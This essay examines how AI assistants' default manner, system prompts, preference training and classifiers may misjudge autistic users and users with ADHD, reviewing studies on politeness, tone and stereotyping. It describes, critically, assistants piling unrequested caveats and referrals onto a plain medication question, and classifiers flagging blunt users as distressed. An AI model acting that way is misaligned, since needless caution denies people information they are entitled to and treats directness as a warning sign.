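# Communication norms in AI assistants and the misjudging of neurodivergent users

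## Neurodivergent communication and the points where an assistant judges its users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Their makers train them to reply in a certain manner, and run other programs alongside them to sort messages and accounts into categories such as "in distress" or "under 18". Some people, including many autistic people and people with ADHD, write in ways these systems may misinterpret. This section covers how often that happens and at which point in the system.

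Suppose a user types "Maximum paracetamol dose in 24 hours. Number only." with no greeting, thanks or reason. The sender may have a headache and want a number. A pharmacist who received this as a text might think the sender rude or hurried, or might start to worry. An assistant might give the number, or might surround it with paragraphs of caution and a suggestion to talk to somebody. A filter that screens for self-harm would score the message, and a question about a painkiller's upper limit could push the score past the threshold for intervention.

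In *Electronic communication in autism spectrum conditions*, Livingston, Ashwin and Shah (2020) describe the replies they received when scheduling research sessions. They sent the same e-mails to autistic and non-autistic adults, and the autistic adults' replies had noticeably fewer niceties and less preamble. Some gave an arrival time of 14:08, or a location in map coordinates, or pointed out a broken link in the researchers' signature. The replies were just as polite, though, and kept strictly to formal address ("Dear Dr"). Plenty of non-autistic people write like this too. The researchers call their observations largely anecdotal and give no counts.

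### Terms

*Neurodivergent* describes a person whose mind differs from what others treat as typical, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. The opposite is *neurotypical*. A rule or design is *neuronormative* when it makes neurotypical ways of thinking and communicating the standard for everyone. An example would be a rule that complaints staff should treat a missing "please" as hostility.

Clinicians define autism by deficits in social communication and by restricted and repetitive behaviour. *Neurodiversity* approaches dispute part of this definition. *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism* explains that, in these approaches, disability emerges from the interaction between a person and a context, so one can change the context as well as the person. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity that are out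 of line with a person's age and impair daily life. Hill, Wells and Chen (2025), in *Narrative and Non-Narrative Discourse Skills in ADHD Across the Lifespan*, cite estimates of adult prevalence from 2.58% to 7.67%, depending on the definition.

*Masking* means hiding or suppressing neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical. In a chat window, it might be as small as adding a cheerful opening line that the writer finds pointless. *ATTUNE* (Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues), a project to adapt a language model to autistic users, cites research linking masking to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and burnout.

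Many autistic people prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism". In *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022) asked 654 autistic adults to tick every term they would be happy to use. 79.5% ticked "autistic person" and 23.9% ticked "person with autism" or one of its variants. Respondents explained that autism is part of who they are, and that "with" makes it sound like a disease or a possession they could put down. The respondents were fluent in English, mostly white and surveyed online, and even among them no term was acceptable to everyone. Keating and colleagues advise respecting each individual's preference.

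### How autistic people and people with ADHD communicate

The traits researchers most often attribute to autistic communication are directness, literal language and sparing use of social cues. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025), a simulation that teaches neurotypical people about autistic communication, gives simple examples of each. In one, somebody asks "Can you open the window?" and an autistic listener answers "Yes", taking it as a question about ability. In another, an autistic speaker says "I don't like your idea at all", meaning only to state an opinion, and the other person hears an attack.

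The evidence that autistic people read language literally is mixed. de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Communication in Autistic Adults*, reviewed recent research and found that autistic adults match or outperform comparable non-autistic adults on structured tasks such as vocabulary tests, but tend to struggle when a task depends on implied or non-literal meaning. In their reading, this difficulty with context persists after controlling for general language ability. *Shutdowns Are Like You’re Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death*, a study of the metaphors that autistic adults use, cites several studies that found no difference in handling metaphor once the groups had equal verbal ability, others that did find one, and two in which autistic participants were better than their peers at inventing new metaphors. The choice of task seems to matter a good deal. An assistant would be wrong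 to assume that an autistic user cannot follow a figure of speech.

According to de Marchena and colleagues, autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions that confirm a shared understanding, while non-autistic people often take the same questions as rude, dominant or a challenge to authority. A user who asks an assistant three times what it means by "soon" may only be trying to make sure they have understood.

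Long, detailed talk about one subject also recurs in the literature. According to figures cited in *Typical versus delayed speech onset influences verbal reporting of autistic interests*, between 70% and 90% of verbal autistic adults have intense interests. The habit of telling people everything one knows about such an interest is called "infodumping". *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* notes that the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry lists monologues on topics of interest and reduced expression of emotion among the social signs of autism. In *Collaborative Job Seeking for People with Autism*, an interview study, one job seeker reported both that others found their written messages blunt and that their level of detail could exhaust the people they were talking to.

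There is less evidence on ADHD. Hill and colleagues gathered 39 studies of how people with ADHD tell stories, explain things and converse. Only three covered adults. All three found that adults with ADHD spoke at greater length, and the two that used storytelling also found more digression. Children with ADHD generally said less than their peers in structured storytelling tasks and more in free conversation. All 39 studies analysed speech, so it is unclear whether the digressions also appear in typed messages, where the writer can cut them before sending.

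Communication can also fail in the other direction, when the assistant's text is too dense for the user. In *Mind wandering during attention performance*, participants with many symptoms of inattention drifted off from the start of a long reading task, while the comparison group's attention faded only in the second half. More mind-wandering went with poorer comprehension, but the correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. In *It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 16 adults with ADHD during video lectures and then asked them about the experience. They link long fixations to mind-wandering in stretches that gave the viewer too little stimulation, so simply stripping material down is not a safe remedy.

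These traits are group tendencies and do not fit everyone. De Marchena and colleagues cite long-running studies in which 35% to 46% of autistic adults, all diagnosed in childhood, took the version of a standard assessment meant for people who do not speak in phrases. Most autism research excludes people with significant cognitive disability, so it offers little evidence about how this group would use an assistant. Other autistic adults have large vocabularies and a practised neurotypical manner, and no reader could tell from their messages that they are autistic. A system that inferred a diagnosis from a blunt sentence would usually be wrong.

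Writing seems to suit many autistic adults. Turna, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Real world evidence for altered communication patterns in individuals with autism*, logged app use on the phones of 27 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults for four months. The autistic group spent 2.6 minutes a day in apps for written communication, compared with 1.1 for the non-autistic group, and 3.1 minutes in apps for calls, compared with 8.2. Most of the daily total of about 27 minutes, though, went to apps such as WhatsApp that combine writing and calls, so the preference appears in only a small part of the data. An online forum contributor quoted in *There is just too much going on there* explained the appeal of writing by calling it "communication stripped to the bare minimum". This sparseness becomes a drawback when the reader is an assistant, which has no face, voice or shared history to go on and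 must get nearly all its information about the sender from the wording.

### Where judgement enters an assistant

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Its maker then usually trains it on human preferences. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. These raters judge answers rather than users, but their preferences affect every user because they shape the assistant's *default manner*: the tone, length, hedging and layout it uses when nobody has asked for anything else. If most raters like a warm opening and tidy headings, users who find both tiresome get them too. Muniganti and colleagues name figures of speech, open-ended questions in several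 parts and dense formatting as defaults that can hinder autistic users.

Companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI does this mainly in its Model Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", in which the model follows the Spec together with applicable instructions from OpenAI, the developer who builds a product on the model, and the user. "Number only" is a user instruction, so the model should follow it within the limits that OpenAI and the developer have set.

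The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, can also require the model to make many judgements about people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026), dated 1 September, asks for a warm tone and for short replies "to avoid overwhelming the person". Claude should adjust its conversation if it suspects that the user is a minor, look out for signs of mania, psychosis or dissociation, and remain "vigilant for any mental health issues" that emerge as a conversation goes on. If someone mentions emotional distress and asks about, say, medications, Claude should withhold the information and address the distress.

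Anthropic qualifies these instructions by telling Claude not to speculate about a user's mental state, name a diagnosis the person has not disclosed, or mistake reasonable disagreement for a loss of contact with reality. The paracetamol message mentions no distress, so the rule on medications does not apply to it as written. Whether Claude applies the rule anyway depends on whether it treats a flat, abrupt tone alone as a sign of distress, which the prompt leaves unclear.

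Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these prompts, quoted a rule about users' tone that Anthropic introduced in November 2025. It says that Claude need not apologise and can insist on kindness if a person is "unnecessarily rude, mean, or insulting". Applying the rule requires a judgement about what counts as unnecessary. Willison also points out that Anthropic does not publish all of Claude's instructions, so outsiders can check only some of them.

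Assistants often run alongside *classifiers*, programs that sort text or accounts into categories. Some classify a single message, and others use an account's history, for example to estimate whether its owner is an adult. A positive result can block a reply, switch the conversation to a different model or change the account's settings. It can also trigger a reminder to the assistant. Anthropic tells Claude that the company may send it reminders "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", and lists six kinds, including an ethics reminder and one for long conversations. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the user's message. The user may notice only that the assistant's manner has changed.

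A classifier's *false positive rate* is the share of people outside a category whom it wrongly places in it. The *base rate* is the share of everyone screened who belong in the category. When the base rate is low, even a small false positive rate can mean that most of the people flagged do not belong in the category.

Human reviewers are the last point of judgment. These employees or contractors may read a flagged conversation and decide what happens to the account. They can catch a classifier's mistake, but they can also misread the same blunt message, as a stranger might misread an e-mail, and they already know it was flagged when they read it.

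### Four ways of being misjudged

An assistant can misjudge a user because of how a message is worded. The user doesn't mention a diagnosis, and the assistant responds to curtness, repeated questions or digression as if they showed anger, confusion or bad intent. This kind of misjudgment most closely resembles ordinary misunderstanding between people, including the mutual kind that autism researchers call the double empathy problem. An experimenter can test for it by wording the same request differently and comparing the answers.

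An assistant can misjudge a user because of a stated identity, even when the message is conventionally worded. For example, a user may write "I am autistic", which is a *disclosure*, and the assistant's advice then shifts towards what its training data associate with autistic people. The user may want some of that shift. The test is to send the same request with and without the disclosure, but it is hard to decide which differences help the user and which reflect stereotypes.

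When a classifier mislabels someone with a category such as "in distress", "abusive" or "under 18", the label determines what happens next, regardless of how the assistant would have interpreted the message. Showing that neurodivergent users are mislabeled more often requires knowing what the classifier decided, what was actually true of the people it judged, and which of them are neurodivergent. Outsiders seldom have this data.

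Finally, a reader or a program may mistake a person's writing for a machine's. *AI-text detectors* are classifiers that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The person who acts on the result is often a teacher or an editor who doesn't run the assistant, and the accused writer may never have used an assistant. To find out whether autistic writers are misjudged this way more often than others, researchers need texts of similar subject and length that autistic and non-autistic people demonstrably wrote themselves.

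## Theory: whose norms an assistant's default manner follows

By default, an assistant may favour neurotypical users both by giving answers that suit them better and by interpreting their messages more accurately. The argument that it does both has four steps.

1. Neurotypical and neurodivergent people tend to follow different communication norms, and each group misreads the other.
2. An assistant's default manner follows one particular set of norms.
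3. Those norms come from text, raters and company rules in which neurotypical preferences predominate.
4. The model also applies these norms when it interprets what users write.

If all four hold, neurodivergent users have to reword their messages more often or put up with worse answers. The evidence is uneven, and almost none of it tests the whole argument.

### The double empathy problem

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, introduced the double empathy problem in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). Psychologists had usually attributed failed conversations between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. Milton argued that the two people bring different experiences and expectations, so each has trouble understanding the other. Autistic people experience this every day, while non-autistic people run into it only occasionally and find it jarring.

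*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which non-autistic people struggled to recognise autistic people's facial expressions and understand their mental states.

In the best-known experiment, Crompton and colleagues told a story to the first person in a chain of eight, who retold it to the second, and so on (*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, 2020). Some chains were all autistic, some all non-autistic and some mixed. The autistic chains kept about as much detail as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost detail faster and their members reported lower rapport. But the 72 participants formed only nine chains, three of each kind, and one forgetful person near the start of a chain affects what everyone after them hears.

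The result for information did not replicate. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 participants and found no significant difference between autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains. This does not refute Milton's broader thesis, which concerns mutual understanding and not just the retelling of stories. But it removes the clearest evidence that mixed pairs lose information, the claim most relevant to somebody asking an assistant for a fact.

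In *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (2017), Sasson and colleagues recorded autistic and non-autistic adults in a mock audition and asked non-autistic raters for their first impressions of short extracts. Raters who saw or heard the speakers judged the autistic ones less favourably and were less willing to spend time with them. Raters who read only a transcript showed no such bias.

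Chat is text, so this finding counts against the argument. An assistant that sees only words might be a fairer judge than a person in the same room. Still, a transcript of an audition differs from a typed request. Everyone in the audition did the same task, which left little room for the differences in greetings, thanks or length that Livingston and colleagues noticed in autistic adults' e-mails. Haroon and colleagues also cite reports from autistic people whose factual posts on public forums drew harsh reactions because others took them as rude. Removing face and voice probably removes some of the bias, but how much remains in typed messages is an open question.

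A conversation with an assistant also differs from Milton's case because only the user can adapt freely. Two people can learn each other's habits over months. A user can learn to add a friendly opening line, but the model adapts only as far as its training, its instructions and any stored memories allow.

### Politeness theory

The standard linguistic account of politeness norms, Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), starts from *face*, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from interference. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face because it makes a claim on somebody's time.

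Someone who needs a file from a colleague has several options:

- *Bald-on-record* speech makes the request without softening it: "Send me the file."
- *Positive politeness* appeals to the wish to be liked: "You're always so organised! Can you send me the file?"
- *Negative politeness* plays down the imposition: "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly send me the file?"
- *Off-record* speech only hints: "I can't find that file anywhere."

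The person can also decide not to ask. Brown and Levinson suggest that speakers choose by estimating how serious the threat to face is:

W = D + P + R

Here W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act counts as an imposition in their culture. As W rises, speakers move down the list. Nobody measures these quantities in units, and the formula mainly expresses the idea that the three factors add up.

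Two people can accept this scheme and still offend each other if they disagree about R. They may disagree, for example, about R for a question that asks somebody to confirm what they meant. Haroon and colleagues link the direct style of many autistic people to a different principle, the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers cooperate by being truthful, clear, relevant and concise. Somebody who types "Number only" follows this principle closely.

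Brown and Levinson's formula implies that bluntness towards a machine is reasonable, because a program has no face to threaten and no power that calls for deference. W, the weight of the face threat, is therefore close to zero. However, models learn from text that people wrote to one another, in which an abrupt message often signalled irritation. A model may have learned that association, but only experiments that vary the wording of a single request can show whether the association changes its answers.

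Politeness norms also vary between countries. The linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that Brown and Levinson's emphasis on individual freedom suits English better than Japanese, in which politeness depends more on using the forms that a relationship requires. An assistant's manner might therefore reflect American customer service as much as neurotypical habits in general, and neurotypical users in Japan or Finland might find it strange too.

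### Hedging and indirectness in models' answers

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared the politeness of models and people using scenarios in which one character asks another for an opinion on a performance, such as a presentation. Each scenario gave the second character's true opinion, from zero to three hearts. Most also gave that character a goal of being informative, kind or both, while some gave no goal, to bring out the model's default.

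In the first experiment, models chose among eight replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The larger models' choices mostly resembled people's, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o but only 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The resemblance was weaker when the goal was purely to inform. People then often called a poor performance bad, while models sometimes still softened the verdict.

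The default manner differed considerably between models. Without a goal, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when its goal was to be informative (a correlation of 0.99), so its default was fairly direct on this narrow task. The default answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were closest to those they gave when the goal was to be both informative and kind (correlations of 0.73 and 0.80).

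In the second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote their own replies. Both gave more compliments as the ratings rose. People also hedged less and were more direct when their replies were positive, but models did this less. Zhao and Hawkins suspect the cause is training that prioritizes avoiding harm over natural conversation. They warn that a listener could mistake hedged praise for faint praise, and that needlessly indirect language takes effort to understand. Both problems could be worse for users who struggle with implied meaning, although the study did not test this.

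The difference was statistically clear but small. Zhao and Hawkins measured how much the overall mixes of politeness strategies differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and got 0.023. They used other language models to label the strategies, then checked the labels by hand.

Another 156 people compared pairs of replies and picked a model's over a human's in 66% of trials. The models' lead was largest when the goal was to be informative. The preferred replies did not differ significantly from the rejected ones in their mix of politeness strategies, so we can't conclude from these choices that people reward hedging, or that training on their preferences produces more of it. Zhao and Hawkins guess that evaluators may have picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

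This study only partly supports the claim that assistants follow neurotypical norms. Zhao and Hawkins did not compare autistic with non-autistic evaluators, and the models they tested are all several generations old. A bigger problem for the claim is that the models hedged more than a general sample of people, most of whom were presumably neurotypical. The models' manner seems to exaggerate one neurotypical habit, and many neurotypical users may dislike it too.

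### What the companies' written rules require

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The 2025 version had a section on default style, which OpenAI summed up as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and on how to adapt it. According to the German news report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), OpenAI has deleted most of the detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely.

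In principle, this helps anyone who dislikes the standard manner. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change because the deletions include references to kindness and to loving humanity, which Mowshowitz considers much more than matters of style. A model still has to answer in some tone, and if the Spec no longer describes one, the tone depends more on the examples and ratings used in training.

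Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by default in the new version, care includes following "relevant social and professional norms". The relevant norms may be obvious for a law firm's chatbot, but they are less obvious in a private chat with an autistic user, where a model will probably fall back on the norms most common in its training data.

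Other additions focus on the individual user. A new subsection covers how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to judge what a user wants. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to this context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. A user who has repeatedly asked for short, plain answers in past conversations should get them without asking again.

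OpenAI also wants models to look beyond the literal instruction. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails people in situations they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what they really want undermines their agency. This balance is harder to strike for users who mean exactly what they write, because looking for unstated wishes, which helps users who have them, may lead the model to read too much into these users' words.

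One of the examples in OpenAI's Spec is a user who might later regret sending an angry e-mail. The model can raise this and help the user to reflect, but should leave the decision to them. That seems sensible, provided the model can tell an angry e-mail from a plain one. An autistic employee who has written "I disagree with this plan" might otherwise get unwanted advice about calming down.

OpenAI has added a set of Under-18 Principles, which draw on developmental science according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT model spec with new safety principles for teens*. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the main additions of October 2026, none of which concerns disability or neurodivergence. Neurodivergent users therefore depend largely on the general rules about context and preferences.

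*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) tells Claude to avoid needless caveats, unrequested moralising, condescension about what people can handle, and assuming bad intent without good reason. Users can ask for blunt feedback. Claude should treat an unknown user as an adult unless there are signs otherwise, and should not guess from inconclusive evidence that someone is a minor. The document forbids illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics, which in many countries include disability, but its style advice does not specifically address neurodivergent users.

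Anthropic also suggests that, for borderline requests, a model imagine everyone who might plausibly send that exact message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. This should help with a curt question about a painkiller, since most people who send it have a headache. But if the model underestimates how many people normally write curtly, it will imagine too many angry or desperate senders.

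Both companies acknowledge that these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

### Who rates the training data

Companies have published little about the raters who compare answers during training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe a team of about 40 contractors. Nineteen answered an anonymous survey about their gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education. The survey had no question about disability or neurodivergence.

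For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers about disability, using a list of difficulties that included a cognitive one. Autism and ADHD do not fit neatly into the cognitive category, and many autistic people would not tick it. No comparable figures for the raters of current models seem to be public, so we do not know whether neurodivergent raters are fairly represented.

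Better representation might change less than one would hope, because of how the standard method combines ratings. The second model, the one that learns to predict raters' choices, gives each answer a score r. It then estimates the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises as A's lead grows. The formula has no term for who the rater is.

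Haroon and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 45 American adults is autistic, so a representative pool of 45 raters would include one autistic person. Suppose that this rater always prefers a terse answer, and the other 44 prefer a warm one 70% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, the warm answer wins about 68% of comparisons. The autistic rater reduces the warm answer's lead in score from 0.85 to 0.77, but further training still pushes the assistant towards the warm answer.

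To do better, a company would have to let the score depend on the user as well as the answer. The scoring model's input includes the request, so it can learn to reward a bare number after "Number only" if raters do, but it cannot learn a minority's unstated preferences from pooled ratings.

Autistic raters might also agree with other raters. Park and colleagues cite research in which autistic participants liked the courteous, clear style of language models, while some users in other studies complained that the answers sound neurotypical. The majority's ratings could outweigh a minority preference in training, but separate evidence is needed to show that such a preference exists.

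### A simulated group project

A model's picture of autistic people could also affect how it interprets them. Park and colleagues studied this picture using a *multi-agent simulation*, in which a language model plays several characters who talk to one another. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model then available to free users of ChatGPT. In a virtual world, it played four college students who had four hours to choose a topic and format for a group assignment and finish it.

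In each run, the researchers added "autistic" to one student's traits and made sure the other three knew. Each student took this role in 30 runs, for a total of 120. Students talked in pairs when they came near each other, between 3 and 12 times per run. After each conversation, the researchers asked both characters a fixed set of questions. The same model wrote every answer, so the answers are evidence about how it portrays the two groups, not about actual people.

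The question of whether there had been specific difficulties was the same for every partner. Non-autistic students reported difficulties in 58% of answers about an autistic partner and 43% of answers about a non-autistic one. Other questions were directly about the partner's neurotype.

| Answers of "yes" | Non-autistic student, about an autistic partner | Autistic student, about a non-autistic partner |
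|---|---|---|
| Treated the partner differently because of neurotype | 77% | 39% |
| Had difficulties because of the partner's neurotype | 35% | 76% |

The autistic students hardly noticed the special treatment. On average, they rated how well the others treated them at 9.2 out of 10, and how differently the others treated them at 2.2 out of 10.

Park and colleagues then analysed the written explanations from 36 of the runs. GPT-4o-mini made the non-autistic students responsible for patience, clear structure and checking in. It described the autistic students as easily overwhelmed, dependent on these efforts and grateful for them. Sometimes an autistic student deducted a point because the others had not acknowledged their needs enough. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent, and that it attributes misunderstandings mainly to them while making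 non-autistic people responsible for fixing them.

The 76% figure can be read another way, since Milton also expected autistic people to encounter these difficulties more often. But the written explanations favour Park and colleagues' reading, because they mention neurotypical people's reliance on hints mostly as something autistic students struggle with. Park and colleagues suggest that a more even-handed model would mention indirectness as a possible cause of trouble whenever it mentions an autistic preference for clarity.

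The design may explain some of the pattern. Asking whether a partner's autism caused difficulties invites answers about autism. The comparison of 58% with 43% is less affected, because that question did not mention neurotype. But no run used a different label, such as "shy" or "left-handed", so part of the gap could come from announcing any unusual trait to the whole group. The significance test also treats answers from the same run as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

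A model that writes stereotyped fiction about students may still treat a real user well. The simulation involved no real users, and its model, GPT-4o-mini, is now old and weak. The stereotype could also do harm when people ask an assistant to explain autism. Haroon and colleagues had 12 neurotypical adults talk to an AI character with a direct and literal style, and most of them thought it portrayed autism accurately. An advisory board of autistic people had helped design the character, so the participants may have been right to trust it. Haroon and colleagues worry that users would accept a false portrayal just as readily.

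### Objections

An assistant needs a default manner because every answer has a length and a tone, and a company that knows nothing about a user might reasonably choose what most people like. This is a good defence of how assistants write, as long as users can change the manner easily and the change lasts. It is a much weaker defence of how they interpret users, because an assistant can reply warmly to everyone without treating a missing greeting as a sign of anger. Assistants must also make some assumptions about users, but they can assume by default that a person probably means what they wrote, which does little harm to neurotypical users.

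A defender of the companies could also point out that their rules already favour directness. Anthropic tells Claude to drop needless caveats, OpenAI has deleted its description of a warm default style, and GPT-4o was fairly direct even in 2025. If current models follow these rules, much of the complaint about hedging is out of date. This is hard to judge because nobody seems to have repeated Zhao and Hawkins's comparison on the models of late 2026. The older models sometimes softened bad news even when the scenario called for plain information, which is a reason to test the behaviour rather than rely on the rule. A rule about how directly the assistant should write also does not cover how it should interpret a user's directness.

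The strongest objection to the argument is that neurodivergent people do not share one style. Some autistic users want every detail and others want only one number, and stripped-down material can lose the attention of people with ADHD. A terse default designed for autistic users would annoy many of them. The argument therefore does not justify replacing the neurotypical default with a neurodivergent one.

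The theory can support letting each user set the assistant's manner and being slow to draw conclusions from a user's style. The company still has to decide how the assistant learns what each user wants. Asking the user is safer than inferring a neurotype from their messages and adjusting to it, because the adjustment would depend on how the model portrays that group. If it followed GPT-4o-mini's portrayal, an autistic user who wanted a short answer might get patience, reassurance and regular offers of help.

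## Experiments on wording: do blunt or impolite messages get worse answers?

If an assistant applies neurotypical norms when it interprets messages, a user who leaves out the usual courtesies should get worse answers. Several recent studies have tested this by varying the tone of requests, and their findings conflict. Hostile wording sharply lowers one model's accuracy and slightly raises another's. Wording that is merely blunt mostly makes little difference.

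### Blunt is not the same as rude

A blunt message only leaves out things such as a greeting, a "please" or a reason for asking, while a rude message adds something such as an insult or a threat. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, defines blunt users as those who write "terse commands or bare requests with no softening language" and do not acknowledge the AI's answers. It defines rude users as dismissive, condescending or hostile. It classified users as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, polite in 5.6% and rude in 0.9%.

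A message such as "Maximum paracetamol dose in 24 hours. Number only." is therefore ordinary for an assistant, even if a pharmacist would find it odd. Most users are blunt, so the maker of an assistant that served blunt users badly would have good reason to notice. These figures also confirm that bluntness towards an AI is a very poor clue to whether somebody is autistic.

Most experiments on tone test insults and added courtesies. The closest match to a blunt message is usually the control condition, a plain question that the researchers call "neutral". For someone who just doesn't write "please", the useful comparison is therefore between the plain question and the polite one, and results about insults have little bearing.

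### Accuracy on exam questions

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The very polite versions opened with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and the very rude ones with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy was 80.8% for very polite questions and 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50.

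The advantage did not last. In a larger study with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, ran the 50 questions again and got 82.2% for very polite and 82.6% for very rude. They then took 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects, and put them to four models in seven tones. The models had to answer with a single letter. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten runs, were:

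| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral (no prefix) | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

GPT-5-nano was most accurate with the plain question, and threats lowered its accuracy by 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was least accurate with the plain question, but its best tone, the threat, raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points, or seven to eight questions out of 570. Rudeness no longer made GPT-4o more accurate. Threats significantly lowered its accuracy, and no other tone had a significant effect.

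GPT-4o scored 0.3 points higher with the plain question than with the polite version, and GPT-5-nano scored 1.3 points higher, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.5 points lower and Flash Lite 2.1 points lower. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's difference was statistically significant. The test compared repeated runs of the same 570 questions, so it shows that the difference recurs on those questions, but not that it would appear on others. The plain version may also have included some polite wording, since in the 50-question test a fixed instruction beginning "Please answer" came before every question, whatever its tone.

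Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile wording triggers safety checks in some models and more intensive reasoning in others. They call this speculative because outsiders cannot see how these models allocate effort.

*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) had the same four models reason step by step before answering, and the pattern changed again. GPT-5-nano's 11-point spread between tones shrank to 0.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash now did best with the neutral version (90.1%) and worst with the rude one (87.7%), while GPT-4o did best with the rude version (89.0%) and worst with the neutral one (87.8%). Kumar and Dobariya had also rewritten the prefixes and switched off Gemini's hidden reasoning, so the cause of these reversals is unclear, but a ranking of tones that changes with such details is a poor basis for advice to users.

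*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) offers one explanation for the conflicting results. In the study, language models graded how relevant search results were, and the tone of the instructions changed how strictly they graded. If an unusual tone makes a lenient model stricter, it may agree better with the reference grades, but the same shift could make an already strict model agree less. Tone can therefore raise or lower a model's score without changing how well it understands the request.

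Evidence from voice assistants is more reassuring. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reports that all eight models tested maintained their performance when the wording itself expressed frustration. However, a language model wrote the frustrated wording, and frustrated people may phrase things differently.

### Directness in three languages

Exam questions test only whether an answer is correct. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, looked at other qualities of answers using PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. They sent each prompt to five models with no earlier conversation, after a polite conversation and after an impolite one, which produced 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses.

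The prompts fall into five categories. Three come from politeness theory: friendly (positive politeness), deferential (negative politeness) and direct (bald-on-record), as in "Explain quantum entanglement." The other two come from a related theory of impoliteness. They are challenging (positive impoliteness), as in "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it," and condescending (negative impoliteness), as in "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway."

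The bald-on-record prompts come closest to the direct style of many autistic people. In English, they had the highest average quality score across the five models, 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.595 for friendly prompts. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek did best with bald-on-record prompts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with friendly ones. Bald-on-record prompts also outscored friendly ones on average in Hindi and Spanish.

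These differences are too uncertain to justify advising people to stop being polite. The category of prompt had no significant effect in English or Hindi. In Spanish, answers to both kinds of impolite prompts scored significantly higher than answers to friendly ones, but answers to direct prompts did not. Mehta and colleagues conclude that no style is best for every language and model. Most importantly for blunt users, directness did not lower the average score.

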